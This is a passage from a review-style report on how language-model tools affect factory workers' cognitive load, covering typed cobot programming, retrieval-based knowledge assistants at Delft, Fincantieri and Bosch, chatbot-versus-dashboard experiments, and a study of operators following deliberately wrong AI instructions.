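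The researchers assumed that a cobot with a program for a station would also have the answer, so they built the display to show it. The language model did not do the sums. Adding programs for the two stations with a teach pendant, or by ticking two boxes in a menu, would have made the later work just as easy.

The design could still help operators who cannot program, since they are otherwise stuck with the old program until a specialist comes. The benefit would be a shorter wait, which Trapero and colleagues did not measure. They also did not measure the load of programming itself, because they recorded heart rate and blinks during the first five minutes of sorting, after the request was in place.

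The bodily signals add little evidence. A drop in heart rate of three beats a minute is consistent with easier work, but the researchers admit that experts disagree about what blinking means. The researchers interpret fewer blinks as a sign of lower load, whereas Gellerstedt's harvester operators held back their blinks when their attention peaked. People may also have blinked less because copying a pattern from a screen requires them to keep their eyes open.

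A fairer test would have people add the same stations by pendant, by typing and from a menu, and measure their cognitive load as they did it. The work at the stations would then be identical for everyone.

### From recording points to checking motion

With the typed system, the operator no longer steers the arm to each position and records it, but somebody still has to. The model in Trapero's experiment could only use positions that the researchers had defined in advance, so a bracket in a new place would have needed a new position.

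The operator now has to put what she wants into words, which can be quick. In *EduSim-LLM* (2026), five tasks in a robot simulator each took over 29 seconds to prepare by manual control and under 21 by typing. But each task was done only once with each method, and timing stopped when the command was sent to the simulator, so the times don't include checking the result.

Speed is also a poor indicator of load. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) reports an experiment with map-editing software in which people rated their workload on the NASA-TLX clearly higher when they could only type requests than when they could also change the map directly. Adding typed requests to direct editing made no significant difference to the ratings. Programming a robot is a different task, but moving a gripper two centimetres to the left is likewise easier to show than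 to describe.

The operator then has to check the program. If she typed a sentence instead of steering the arm to each point, she has not yet seen the arm at any of them. Trapero and colleagues concede that operators had to match a written list of coordinates to the real workplace in their heads, which takes extra mental effort, and they recommend a 3D preview. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes plausible programs for ABB industrial robots that failed in simulation because the arm could not reach a target or made an unsafe movement while recovering from a problem.

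Software can do some of this checking. In *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026), 18 people programmed a robot arm by chatting with a language model. Half could also run automatic checks of the simulated motion for collisions, excessive speed, places where a hand could get trapped and two other problems. If a check found a problem, they could press a button to have the model fix it.

On a scale from 0 to 10, programs made with the checks scored 6.8 on the easiest task, against 5.6 for programs made without them. On the next task the scores were 6.7 and 5.4, and on the hardest the difference was not significant. The scores came from the same five checks, so they favour the group that could see the checks, and they do not measure whether the robot did its job. One participant complained that a fix left the robot stuck trying to avoid an object when it could have moved above it.

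NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the checks improved programs without adding load. But one participant admitted to "just being kind of lazy" and pressing the buttons again whenever a fix had not worked, without studying what was wrong. For such participants, the load may have stayed the same because they did little checking.

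## Factory knowledge assistants: from user tests to a two-year deployment

An operator can usually choose when to reprogram a robot, but a stoppage comes without warning. When a filling machine halts with an error code she has never seen, someone has probably solved the problem before. The fix may be in a manual, an old issue report or the memory of a colleague who has gone home, and she has to find it while the line is stopped.

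A factory knowledge assistant does the searching for workers. Like the voice assistant tested at Sapienza University, it finds passages in the company's documents and uses a language model to answer from them. A research group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands tested several such assistants with staff from two detergent factories.

### Why a stoppage sets off a search

The two factories make over a hundred kinds of detergent on lines that can switch quickly between them. *Factory Operators’ Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that two operators typically run each line, in eight-hour shifts around the clock. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating CLAICA* (Kernan Freire, Niforatos and colleagues, 2023) reports that a line can break down up to 30 times in a shift, or about once every 16 minutes.

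Operators write down little of what they learn from these stoppages. One described getting a stopped line moving by pouring water over a canister. Another said the standard work instructions dated from 2003 or 2004. The factory had a digital system for reporting problems, but operators found it unreliable and often didn't use it. Kernan Freire explains in *LLM-Powered Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing among Factory Operators* (2025) that novices therefore learn mostly from experienced colleagues, who may be busy, forget things or retire.

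Nobody measured the time lost to problems that somebody had already solved, but one participant estimated it at a few hours a week and another at half an hour a day for each team on a line.

Good documentation does not remove the need to search either. The Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri has over 100 manuals for one naval system, each with hundreds of procedures. Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* that many procedures cover the same symptoms. For example, if a pump's vibration readings vanish from the screen, the cause may be a loose cable or a broken sensor. Aircraft technicians also have to consult several manuals for one job. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026) cites evidence that technicians are less willing to search when the effort seems greater than the benefit.

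Most of this searching is extraneous load, and the operator can't watch the rest of the line while she reads.

### From a question to an answer

The usual design is called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Knowledge Sharing in Manufacturing using Large Language Models*, Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the version they built for the detergent factories.

1. *Cut up the documents.* The software splits manuals and operators' issue reports into passages of about 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words.
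2. *Turn each passage into numbers.* Another program converts every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. *Find the closest passages.* The software converts the operator's question in the same way and picks the passages with the most similar vectors.
4. *Write the answer.* The language model receives the question and these passages. Its instructions tell it not to respond if the passages contain nothing relevant.
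5. *Show the sources.* The operator can open the passages underneath the answer.

A common measure of similarity in the third step, which Rossi and colleagues also used, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a question *q* and a passage *p* the formula is:

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …) / (length of q × length of p)

If vectors had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) would score 0.96 against a passage at (4, 3) and 0.6 against one at (5, 0), so the software would pick the passage at (4, 3).

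The Delft tool searched manuals and operators' reports separately and gave two answers, so that operators could tell an official procedure from a colleague's tip.

### Where an error can enter

Rossi and colleagues tested this design on 25 faults from Fincantieri's manuals. They asked about each fault in four ways, using either the manual's exact terms or vaguer synonyms, and either naming the right manual or leaving it out. Then they checked the answers of the best of their three language models by hand:

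| How the operator asks | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Exact terms, names the manual | 8% |
| Exact terms, does not name the manual | 36% |
| Vague terms, names the manual | 36% |
| Vague terms, does not name the manual | more than half |

People who know the equipment and its documents get good answers from the assistant, but newcomers who know neither get mostly wrong ones, which is a problem for a tool promoted mainly as a help for beginners.

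Many of the problems start with the search. Even with exact terms, the four passages the software retrieved included the right one only 41 per cent of the time, and with vague terms only 19 per cent. The language model often made up for this by adapting similar procedures, but an operator who checked the sources of such an answer would not find the correct procedure there.

Missing documents also cause errors. When the researchers removed a fault and its remedy from the collection, 52 to 68 per cent of the answers were wrong if the question used exact terms or named the manual, and 72 per cent were wrong if it did neither. The model sometimes reused the wrong procedure or merged several into one.

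Rossi and colleagues used small models that could run on a single graphics card because Fincantieri's manuals are confidential. A stronger model would do better, but even then, writing the answer was probably not the weakest step. In 2023, Kernan Freire and colleagues asked several models 20 questions and gave them the relevant factory text, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 97.5 out of 100 for factual accuracy. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but they still can't look up fixes that nobody wrote down.

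### The CLAICA test

The Delft group built CLAICA (Continuously Learning AI Cognitive Assistant) before they began using language models. It matched each message to one of a fixed list of requests, then looked up the answer in a network that linked symptoms to causes and solutions. It also took data from the machines, so it could suggest the current product or error code as a button instead of asking the operator to type it.

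Twelve of the 83 people who tried the assistant worked in factories. The others were master's students and researchers in human–computer interaction. Participants had ten minutes for eight tasks, such as finding instructions, asking for help with a foaming filling machine and recording its settings. Then they filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

| Comparison | NASA-TLX scores | Could chance explain the difference? |
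|---|---|---|
| Factory workers and others (medians) | 38 and 45 | yes (p = 0.24) |
| Smartphone and laptop (averages) | 42 and 44 | yes (p = 0.52) |
| With and without training (averages) | 46 and 36 | unlikely (p < 0.05) |

Factory experience made no clear difference to cognitive load, although a group of 12 is too small to rule one out. The factory workers took longer over the tasks than the others, with a median of 503 seconds against 381, but rated the assistant much easier to use, at 74 out of 100 against 49. Kernan Freire and colleagues suggest that the workers may have been comparing it with the poor software at their own workplace, or may have wanted a tool designed for them to succeed.

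The researchers expected people with laptops to be faster, but they were not. The buttons may have cancelled out the advantage of a keyboard. If so, an operator loses little by using the assistant on her phone at the machine.

People who had watched a five-minute training video about the assistant reported a load 10 points higher than people who had not, and they did not complete more tasks or finish significantly faster. They may have been trying to remember the video as they worked, or it may have led them to expect too much of the assistant. However, the untrained group was older and took the test at another time and place, which could explain some of the difference.

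Everybody in the test used CLAICA, so the test cannot show whether the assistant lowers load compared with searching a manual or asking a colleague. Participants also didn't have to act on what they found. Their written comments do show what made the tool tiring. Of the 148 comments, 34 were about its failure to understand different ways of phrasing a request, which a modern language model handles far better.

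### Two years, in half-hour sessions

The Delft group worked with the factories in four phases, starting in 2021:

1. *A researcher as the assistant.* Six operators wore headsets at the line and described how they had solved problems. A researcher played the part of the software.
2. *Text only.* Eleven operators and managers tried a text-based assistant that took its data from a simulated production line.
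3. *Live data.* A smartphone version accepted speech and text and was connected to the real line. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to answer questions from operators' recorded knowledge, and advised operators when to change the speed of the line.
4. *Manuals and reports.* Thirteen people tried the retrieval tool described above. They asked about recent problems and recorded a solution of their own.

In what Kernan Freire and colleagues call a deployment, nobody relied on an assistant for a whole shift. Most sessions in the later phases lasted 15 to 30 minutes, partly because the factories worried about safety and lost production. The evidence is 251 comments from about 40 operators, managers and technicians, and the researchers did not measure workload or repair times.

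The fourth phase also overlaps with the factory study of the retrieval tool. Both describe four managers and five operators at a detergent factory and include some identical remarks, so the participants are evidently the same nine people, and their opinions count as one piece of evidence. They answered an online survey without a researcher present.

### What helped

Operators most liked being able to look up how they or someone else had solved the same problem before, so they didn't have to remember a fix from three months ago. They also liked getting quick answers to small questions and seeing which documents an answer came from.

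Most people thought novices would benefit most from the assistant. They disagreed about whether it would shorten training, and one operator expected it to make new colleagues more independent instead. The clearest case for the assistant is the night shift at the second factory, when one operator runs a line alone and has few people to ask.

Everyone liked sharing solutions to breakdowns, but opinions on sharing machine settings were divided. Managers had noticed large differences in speed between operators and wanted them all to follow the best practice. One experienced operator objected that the right speed depends on the product and the condition of the line, and that everyone has their own technique. Another wanted to know how colleagues reached higher speeds. The researchers eventually concentrated on breakdowns, where the benefit was clear to all.

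### What cost effort

Speech was difficult from the start because noise interfered with it, factory jargon confused the speech recognition, and the headsets became uncomfortable after a while. So the Delft group dropped voice for the second phase and later brought it back as an option. Whirlpool staff who used a voice assistant while testing appliances had asked for such a headset, but they worked in a laboratory.

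Some people wanted to type a single keyword instead of a sentence, and some older operators struggled with the smartphone, so a version for ordinary computers suited them better. The wireless network was so unreliable that operators sometimes waited 30 seconds for a reply. One manager pointed out that if the system has no record of a problem, the time spent asking about it is wasted.

Recording knowledge for others was the largest burden. The form in the fourth phase had fields for the location, problem, cause and solution, and optional fields for asking "why?" five times to find the root cause. A language model then checked the report for gaps in its logic, and an authorised employee had to approve it. If a line stops 30 times in a shift, spending two minutes reporting each stoppage would take an hour in total.

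The assistant therefore removes some load and shifts some from novices to experts. Novices save effort by asking it questions, but experts have to write and approve the answers, usually without getting anything back. Managers wanted detailed reports, while operators wanted to enter as little as possible. One operator said nobody had enough time to keep earlier systems up to date. The company that worked on CLAICA introduced a monthly cash reward for the workers who shared the most high-quality knowledge.

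People have little reason to use an assistant that starts almost empty, so they are unlikely to add to it. The researchers loaded CLAICA with about 100 solved problems before the test, which was enough for the eight test tasks but not for a production line.

### A sticker over the camera

In some trials, cameras above the line tracked where operators stood so that the assistant could suggest the nearest machine. The software reduced each person to an anonymous stick figure, and factory employees had no access to the data. The workers' council and every operator the researchers asked had approved the tracking. Somebody still put a sticker over one of the lenses. The managers wanted the tracking repaired, but the researchers took the sticker as a refusal and switched the system off.

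Operators disagreed about the tracking. One refused to take part because of it, while another said that management should buy enough cameras to cover the whole line or none at all. Most worried that managers would watch them and judge them unfairly, but the majority would still accept tracking if it clearly helped them and managers could not see the data.

Kernan Freire and colleagues warn that operators may resist any system that gives managers a clearer picture of their work. When a manager asked why output had been low, operators could reply that the production data were wrong, and some had little interest in making the data more accurate.

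Knowledge is also a source of pride and sometimes of power. Managers said some operators withheld knowledge to protect their position, though one operator blamed a misunderstanding. An expert who puts everything into the assistant may well become easier to replace, and it is unclear whether the knowledge then belongs to the worker or the company.

Participants also feared that a wrong answer could cause an accident, which is a serious concern in a plant full of chemicals.

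### When they would rather ask a person

One operator in the factory study wrote, "It's faster and easier to ask an expert colleague working near me." A colleague can look at the machine, ask what the operator has already tried and notice something she left out. Mechanical problems are especially hard to put into words, and one suggestion was to let people send pictures.

The preference is reasonable when an expert is nearby and free, but asking her adds to her load, because she has to stop what she is doing, often at another line that also needs watching. Under the factory's rules, operators first try to solve a problem themselves and then call an expert operator, a shift leader or the technical service. The researchers suggest using the assistant before calling anyone, which would spare experts the routine questions.

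### Assistants in 2025 and 2026

Much recent research tests how well the software answers and includes little about the people who use it. In *FactoryLLM* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026), three models used about 600 pages of documents to answer 30 maintenance questions about a self-driving factory vehicle and its software. All three scored above 0.88 out of 1 for groundedness, which measures how well the retrieved text supports an answer but not whether the software retrieved the right text.

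Tests with operators remain small. *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025) describes an informal study at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which three people with experience of the equipment rated answers to six prepared questions. Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim (2026) found in *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing* that much of the literature on human-centred factories is still conceptual. *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) reports that some newer assistants also answer questions about live machine data, such as whether a machine is overheating.

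*SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of an assistant in daily use, one that has run on an active production line at the German engineering company Bosch for more than eight months. Bosch had already tried an ordinary retrieval system, which ranked the right document first for 16 of 26 test questions. The new system did so for 25. Maintenance experts rated the answers to 23 of these questions, and the average rating rose from 45 to 84 per cent of the maximum.

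When an operator asks the old system why a welding station keeps producing scrap after the electrodes have been replaced, its search for similar text tends to return instructions for replacing electrodes. But the real cause may be a failed cylinder that stops a gripper from closing, which leaves the part in the wrong position.

The new system compares the operator's question with past repairs field by field. A language model picks out the details the operator mentioned, and the software scores each past repair using weights that Bosch's experts chose: 0.40 for the symptom, 0.15 each for the component and error code, and 0.10 each for the station, process and line. Symptoms get a similarity score between 0 and 1, while codes and names either match or do not.

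Suppose an operator names a station, a component and a symptom. A past repair with the same station and component and a symptom similarity of 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.57. The software then divides this score by 1 + (1/3 − 1/6) because only three of the six fields match, which gives 0.49. A repair at the same station with a different component and a symptom similarity of 0.2 would score below 0.2. The final ranking combines this score with two other ways of comparing the texts.

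This design should reduce the problem Rossi and colleagues found with vague wording, because a station number or error code is the same however the operator describes the fault.

By April 2026 the system had given 10,664 answers in 8,034 sessions, or about 1.3 per session. Users flagged 529 answers as doubtful, and experts confirmed that 400 of them were wrong, which is 3.75 per cent of all answers. Zhang and colleagues stress that nobody checked the unflagged answers, so accuracy could be at most 96.25 per cent. It may be much lower, since an operator who gets a useless answer may ask a colleague instead of reporting it.

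Zhang and colleagues argue that putting the right document first reduces cognitive load when time is short. This is plausible, but they did not measure load or report how much time was saved. Steady use over eight months does suggest people found the assistant worth consulting, which the short Delft sessions could not show.

Bosch also found a way to reduce the work of adding information to the assistant. Plant staff built a dashboard that lists stations whose records nobody has loaded and stations where users ask about problems that match no past repair. One station had 72 such questions. Specialists can write answers for the gaps users encounter most often, so operators do not have to document every stoppage in case somebody needs it later.

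## Chatbots and dashboards for production data

Knowledge assistants like the one at Bosch answer from written text, but machines also produce figures all day, such as energy use, idle time, cycle time and scrap. People in factories usually read these on a dashboard, a screen of charts, tables and counters. Some software companies now offer chatbots that look up the figures on request. *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites one company that declares dashboards dead and another that expects them to develop alongside AI.

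### Everything in view or one answer at a time

Suppose an operator wants to know which of three moulding machines stood idle longest this week. On a dashboard, she has to find the right page, set the dates and ignore irrelevant charts. She can then compare three bars side by side and look back at them as often as she likes.

With a chatbot, an operator doesn't have to search a dashboard for a figure. She can ask which machine was idle longest and read "machine 2, 41 hours". If she then asks how much power each machine draws while idle, she has to remember the earlier answer or scroll back to it. She also learns only what she asked about, whereas a dashboard might have shown her that machine 3 was scrapping more parts than usual.

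A dashboard can also reduce the load on memory if its layout never changes. Dhanoa and colleagues trace this idea to Hutchins's work on distributed cognition, the view that people's surroundings are part of how they think. An operator who knows the scrap rate is always in the top left corner can look there instead of remembering the number.

Long chats can themselves add to cognitive load. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 34 finance professionals to carry out a complex valuation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and used software to estimate cognitive load from the transcripts. Cluttered or wandering conversation had the strongest negative link with work quality, about three times as strong as that of task difficulty. Quality suffered most when the model changed the subject. This is a correlation from office work, and most questions about a machine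 need a much shorter conversation, but the finding may still apply when an operator has to piece together a decision from many answers.

### Cognitive fit

Cognitive fit is the idea that a display helps most when its form matches the task. Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, proposed it in 1991 to settle a long argument about whether graphs or tables are better. When the form doesn't match the task, people have to translate what they see before they can use it, which takes up working memory.

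Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested whether people do better when a display matches the question. They asked 128 business students about deposits and withdrawals over a year. Some questions were about relationships, such as which month had the biggest gap between the two, which is easy to see on a graph. Others asked for exact amounts, which are easier to read from a table. *Decision making with visualizations* (Padilla, Creem-Regehr and colleagues, 2018) reports that the students finished faster when the display matched the question, and that performance improved markedly on the questions about exact amounts.

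The students generally preferred tables to graphs. Vessey and Galletta advised designers to study the tasks people have to do rather than give managers the displays they want.

On this view, a chatbot should suit a question like "What was the melt temperature at 10:15?", and a line chart should suit one like "When did the temperature start to drift?" Most real questions are harder to classify. Padilla and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict whether a task and a display will match, beyond the broad division into spatial and verbal tasks.

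### The experiment with 134 managers

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* describes an experiment that compared a chatbot with a dashboard. The researchers recruited managers in manufacturing and related industries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After they removed people who were ineligible, dropped out, ignored instructions or failed attention checks, 134 remained, of whom 113 were responsible for operations or production.

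Sixty-four participants used the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and fetched figures from a database, and 70 used the dashboard. Both drew on the same year of invented but realistic factory data. Everyone did three tasks in the same order:

1. *Look up a day.* On which day in May did the factory consume the most energy?
2. *Choose a machine.* Managers want to fit one cutting machine with an automatic power-down. Judging by how long the machines stand idle and how much energy they use meanwhile, where would it help most? Participants also had to name a second choice.
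3. *Assign three crews.* A maintenance crew, a process crew and a quality crew can each work on one machine. Participants had to weigh up a list of indicators for each crew and could not pick two machines of the same type.

The researchers calculated the complexity of each task in advance with a formula by the management scholar Robert Wood:

complexity = pieces of information needed at each step + 2 × links between steps

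A link means that one step depends on the result of another. The first task needs three pieces of information and has no links, so it scores 3. The second scores 7 + 2 × 1 = 9, and the third 19 + 2 × 6 = 31.

After each task, participants filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire. These are the results, with the load averages calculated from the published figures for the chatbot group and for all participants:

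| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 3 | 9 | 31 |
| Load with the chatbot (0 to 100) | 14 | 23 | 40 |
| Load with the dashboard (0 to 100) | 34 | 34 | 51 |
| Chatbot's advantage in load, on the model's scale | 1.74 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy with the chatbot | 93% | 87% | 47% |
| Accuracy with the dashboard | 86% | 83% | 50% |
| Seconds taken with the chatbot | 81 | 209 | 380 |
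| Seconds taken with the dashboard | 118 | 181 | 339 |

The chatbot group reported a lower load on all three tasks, but the advantage shrank after the first. It was still statistically significant on the hardest task (p = 0.006), although the researchers write in their discussion that it disappeared as tasks grew more complex. The chatbot group's lead in accuracy and speed was significant only on the easiest task.

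### What 1.74 means

The steps between NASA-TLX ratings may not be equally large, so the researchers compared the two groups with a statistical model instead of subtracting one average from the other. The model assumes that each person feels a load that nobody can observe directly and picks the rating closest to it. It then estimates how much this hidden load differs between the groups.

One unit on the scale is one standard deviation of the random variation in people's ratings, after allowing for some people rating everything higher than others do. If two people had the same rating habits and one used the dashboard while the other used the chatbot, a gap of 0 would mean that each was equally likely to feel the higher load. A gap of 1.74 means that the dashboard user would feel the higher load about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for a gap of 0.91 and 71 per cent for 0.78.

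### Did harder tasks really shrink the benefit?

The researchers conclude that the chatbot helps less as tasks become more complex. They suggest that harder tasks require people to remember, compare and check more, which is easier when the figures stay on the screen.

Because the tasks came in a fixed order, practice alone could also explain why the gap shrank. Anyone can type a question into a chatbot, but a new dashboard takes some learning. People who used the dashboard had to find their way around it during the first task, and by the second they knew where things were. The gap could therefore have shrunk even if all three tasks had been equally hard.

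The load ratings fit this explanation fairly well. The second task was three times as complex as the first, yet the dashboard group's average stayed at 34. The third task was more than three times as complex as the second, and load rose by 17 points in both groups, so the gap hardly changed. If complexity were the main reason the gap shrank earlier, it would probably have shrunk here too. Practice probably explains much of the change, though tiredness may also have contributed.

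The researchers used a fixed order because the later tasks assumed that people knew the scenario and the interface from the earlier ones. Mixing the order would have given participants different amounts of practice before each task. Training everyone on the dashboard first, until they stopped getting faster, could separate the effects of practice and complexity.

Operators use the same dashboard every day, so it matters whether practice narrowed the gap. If it did, the 20-point gap on the first task has little bearing on them, and the gap of about 11 points on the later tasks may still overstate the difference for them. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that chat suits occasional users and a graphical display suits long-term ones.

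However, the dashboard in the experiment was simpler than many real ones because it had only the views and functions that the tasks required. A chatbot could compare more favorably with a cluttered factory dashboard.

### How much the accuracy scores show

On the hardest task, the researchers used a formula to rank every permitted choice of three machines, and scored participants on how close their choice came to the best one. The scores of 47 and 50 per cent therefore don't mean that about half the answers were right. By a rough calculation, picking machines at random would earn between 40 and 50 per cent. Neither group clearly did better than guessing, so the task can't show which interface leads to better decisions on hard questions.

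Participants could not have known the scoring formula, because the instructions did not mention that it gave each indicator a fixed weight and compared each machine mostly with others of its own type. A participant who chose sensibly on other grounds could score badly. The researchers acknowledge that other answers may be reasonable and that the scores measure agreement with their own model.

### A question that somebody else has written

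Twenty-nine of the 64 chatbot users pasted some or all of a task's text into the chat. They were 59 seconds faster on average than the others, and 132 seconds faster on the hardest task, but their load ratings were not significantly lower. They may have been faster even without pasting.

The experiment gave participants written questions, whereas operators first have to notice that something is wrong and work out what to ask. The data also did not change during the task, so participants had nothing to monitor. Watching for problems is one of the main reasons operators use dashboards, and a chatbot that only answers questions can't help with that.

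No machine operators took part either. Managers choosing where to send a crew have minutes to decide at a quiet desk, while an operator may have to read the same figures between alarms and while wearing gloves.

The researchers also expected the chatbot to help people who were least comfortable with data the most. They found no reliable evidence of this in load or time. The group with the lowest data skills scored 12 points higher on accuracy with the chatbot than with the dashboard, but the researchers' planned comparison was not significant. Participants rated their own skills, which people often overestimate.

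A current model could probably do most of the comparing in the third task, leaving the manager to check a single recommendation. This would change the kind of load on hard tasks, but not necessarily the amount.

### Twenty people who used both

The same group had run a smaller study in 2025, described by Figliè and colleagues. Its 20 participants, nearly all with a background in computer science, stood in for industrial managers. They did one simple look-up and one harder problem with each of two tools, a chatbot and a commercial dashboard. The dashboard came from Zerynth, a company where one of the researchers holds a senior post.

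Average load was lower with the chatbot on all four tasks, but the difference was significant only on the first, perhaps again because people were still learning the dashboard. Task difficulty had no consistent effect on how the two interfaces compared. One of the two harder tasks asked almost the same question about idle machines as the larger experiment. On that task, chatbot users took roughly half as long as dashboard users and gave better answers. On the other, they took about 30 per cent longer, though this could be due to chance. With ten people per interface on each task, the study could detect only large effects.

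The interviews help explain the ratings. One participant called the chatbot "one shot, in the sense that you ask, he answers". Others said it spared them from remembering figures while switching between pages. On the dashboard, one person zoomed in on a machine and could not get back, and another had to reopen and sort the same views repeatedly to compare machines.

Participants also described work that the chatbot created. Some asked the same question twice to see whether the answer changed, and one lost confidence when the chatbot changed its answer after being challenged. The dashboard took more effort, but it showed the figures behind a conclusion, which made participants more confident. Checking the chatbot's answers may be one reason its advantage in load over the dashboard was not larger.

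Their choices for future use reflect this. If speed mattered most, 15 would choose the chatbot and 3 the dashboard. If they needed to be confident in the information, 18 would choose the dashboard and none the chatbot. In both cases, the others would use either. For complex tasks, 5 would choose the chatbot, 5 the dashboard, and 10 had no preference.

The managers in the larger experiment were similarly cautious and no more willing to act on the chatbot's answer alone than on the dashboard's figures alone. However, chatbot users were more willing than dashboard users to rely on their findings if they could verify them with another analytical tool.

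One participant in the smaller study said that a dashboard helps when you don't yet know what to ask, and a chatbot helps once you do. That describes the difference better than the researchers' division into easy and hard tasks, because an operator may or may not know what to ask, whether the fault is simple or complicated.

### When chat raised the load

Earlier studies found disadvantages to chat and text-based interfaces. Nguyen, Sidorova and Torres (2022), in *User interactions with chatbot interfaces vs. Menu-based interfaces*, compared a customer service chatbot with ordinary menus. The chatbot users reported higher cognitive load, less sense of control and lower satisfaction. Figliè and colleagues also cite a 2003 experiment on database searches, in which people reported lower load with a visual interface than with a text-based one, regardless of how hard the task was.

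Figliè and colleagues suggest that the technology explains the difference, since the chatbot in the 2022 study probably did not use a modern language model. That is likely a large part of the explanation, judging by the complaints about CLAICA, which had no language model. But a better language model does not necessarily restore the user's sense of control, because she still can't see what else she could have asked for.

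### A combined design

Dhanoa and colleagues interviewed 16 dashboard experts in 14 countries, and almost all expected dashboards to survive for monitoring and recurring questions, combined with language and other ways of interacting. Many of them build, sell or study dashboards, so their opinion is not surprising, but the managers' and students' results point in the same direction. At a moulding machine, a combined design might work like this:

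1. The dashboard stays on the screen, with the scrap rate and melt temperature always in the same place.
2. The operator sees the scrap rate rising. She taps the curve and asks when the rise began and what else changed at that time. Tapping saves her from typing the machine and the date.
3. The assistant answers in one sentence, marks the moment on the curve and places the temperature chart next to it.
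4. She looks at the two curves to see whether the answer is right.

Researchers have already built systems that connect chat to charts. Dhanoa and colleagues describe DIANA, an assistant that highlights the chart it is describing, and InterChat, which lets users select something on a chart to show what a question refers to. Another system, DynaVis, responds to a request by changing the chart and adding a control, so that the user can make the next adjustment without typing.

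The design should save the operator the most effort at the fourth step. With a chatbot alone, she has to ask again or search elsewhere to check an answer, but here the evidence is already in front of her.

A combined design could also make a dashboard less useful if the assistant rearranges the screen for each person. Operators could no longer rely on knowing where to look, and a colleague taking over the shift would see a different layout. Some of the experts worried that personalised dashboards would weaken people's shared understanding of the data. New charts should therefore appear in a separate area, without changing the fixed layout.

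Neither of the two experiments on factory data tested a chatbot and a dashboard together. The closest evidence is the map-editing experiment, in which adding typed requests to direct editing made no significant difference to people's load. For an operator who knows her dashboard well, adding a chatbot may likewise change little on an ordinary day and help mainly with questions the dashboard's designers did not foresee.

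## When the assistant is wrong: checking and over-reliance

A chart next to an answer helps an operator only if she looks at it. Over-reliance on an assistant, which psychologists call automation bias, leads to two kinds of mistake. An operator makes a commission error if she replaces a working valve because the assistant recommended it, and an omission error if she misses a leak because the assistant raised no warning.

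The chemical control room experiment could hardly measure either kind, because the panel's advice was mostly sound. Researchers have to include bad advice deliberately to see how people handle it. The people who used the panel did, however, seem to understand the plant less well.

### Three wrong instructions out of sixteen

In the University of Vienna master's thesis *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) reports two laboratory studies at the Know Center, a research company in Graz. In both, participants wore an augmented-reality headset and mixed coloured water on a bench that imitates an industrial machine, with six vessels, sensors and pumps. The headset highlighted the relevant parts and recorded where they looked.

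In the first study, 36 people completed three tasks. Half had a manual floating in their field of view. The other half had the same manual and an assistant, built on an OpenAI language model, that answered spoken questions in writing and aloud. The assistant's advice was highly accurate.

In the second study, 18 new people used the assistant, but in the first task 3 of its 16 instructions were wrong. The mistakes were plausible, and participants could spot them only by thinking about the setup or comparing the advice with the manual, which was still correct. The headset showed the relevant page of the manual beside the chat. In the other two tasks the assistant made no mistakes. Participants did not know until the end that the errors were deliberate.

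Eleven of the 18 people followed at least one wrong instruction. Five followed one, two followed two, and four followed all three. Together, the 18 people followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions, or 39 per cent.

These eleven people completed 69 per cent of the steps in the first task correctly, compared with 94 per cent for the other seven. On average, each of the eleven followed about two wrong instructions, which accounts for roughly half of the gap. They also did somewhat worse in the later tasks, when the advice was right, so they may have been less careful or less skilled in general.

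### Did trust cause the mistakes?

After the first task, people who had followed more wrong instructions reported more trust in the AI (a correlation of 0.59). Rejc concludes that people who trusted the assistant more were more likely to follow its mistakes.

The order of events suggests another explanation, that catching the assistant's mistakes lowered people's trust in it. Before the first task, the two groups trusted the AI about equally, at 3.1 and 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. Afterwards, trust had dropped to 2.2 among the seven who followed no wrong instruction, but only to 2.9 among the eleven who did. The eleven may not have noticed that anything was wrong.

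The seven did not regain their trust during the two error-free tasks. If a factory introduces an assistant too early, its most careful operators may therefore stop using it, while those who didn't notice the mistakes carry on.

### Twice the load with bad advice

After each task, participants rated their workload on the six NASA-TLX scales, which ran from 1 to 20 here. The last row below combines the published averages for the eleven and the seven.

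| Average workload | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Manual and accurate assistant | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Manual and assistant with errors in task 1 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 6.0 |

The accurate assistant made almost no difference to cognitive load. With the faulty one, load in the first task was nearly twice as high, perhaps because people had to work out why the advice did not fit the bench in front of them.

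The two studies involved different people, so the comparison is rough. Load also stayed higher in the second and third tasks, when the advice was correct. People may have remained wary, or the second group may have rated everything higher. The first group answered the questionnaire on a screen and the second on paper, and Rejc notes that format can influence workload ratings.

In the second study, people who avoided the wrong instructions reported no more load than those who followed them. Checking apparently did not feel like a large burden, although a comparison of seven people with eleven could easily miss a moderate difference.

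### Looking at the manual without comparing it

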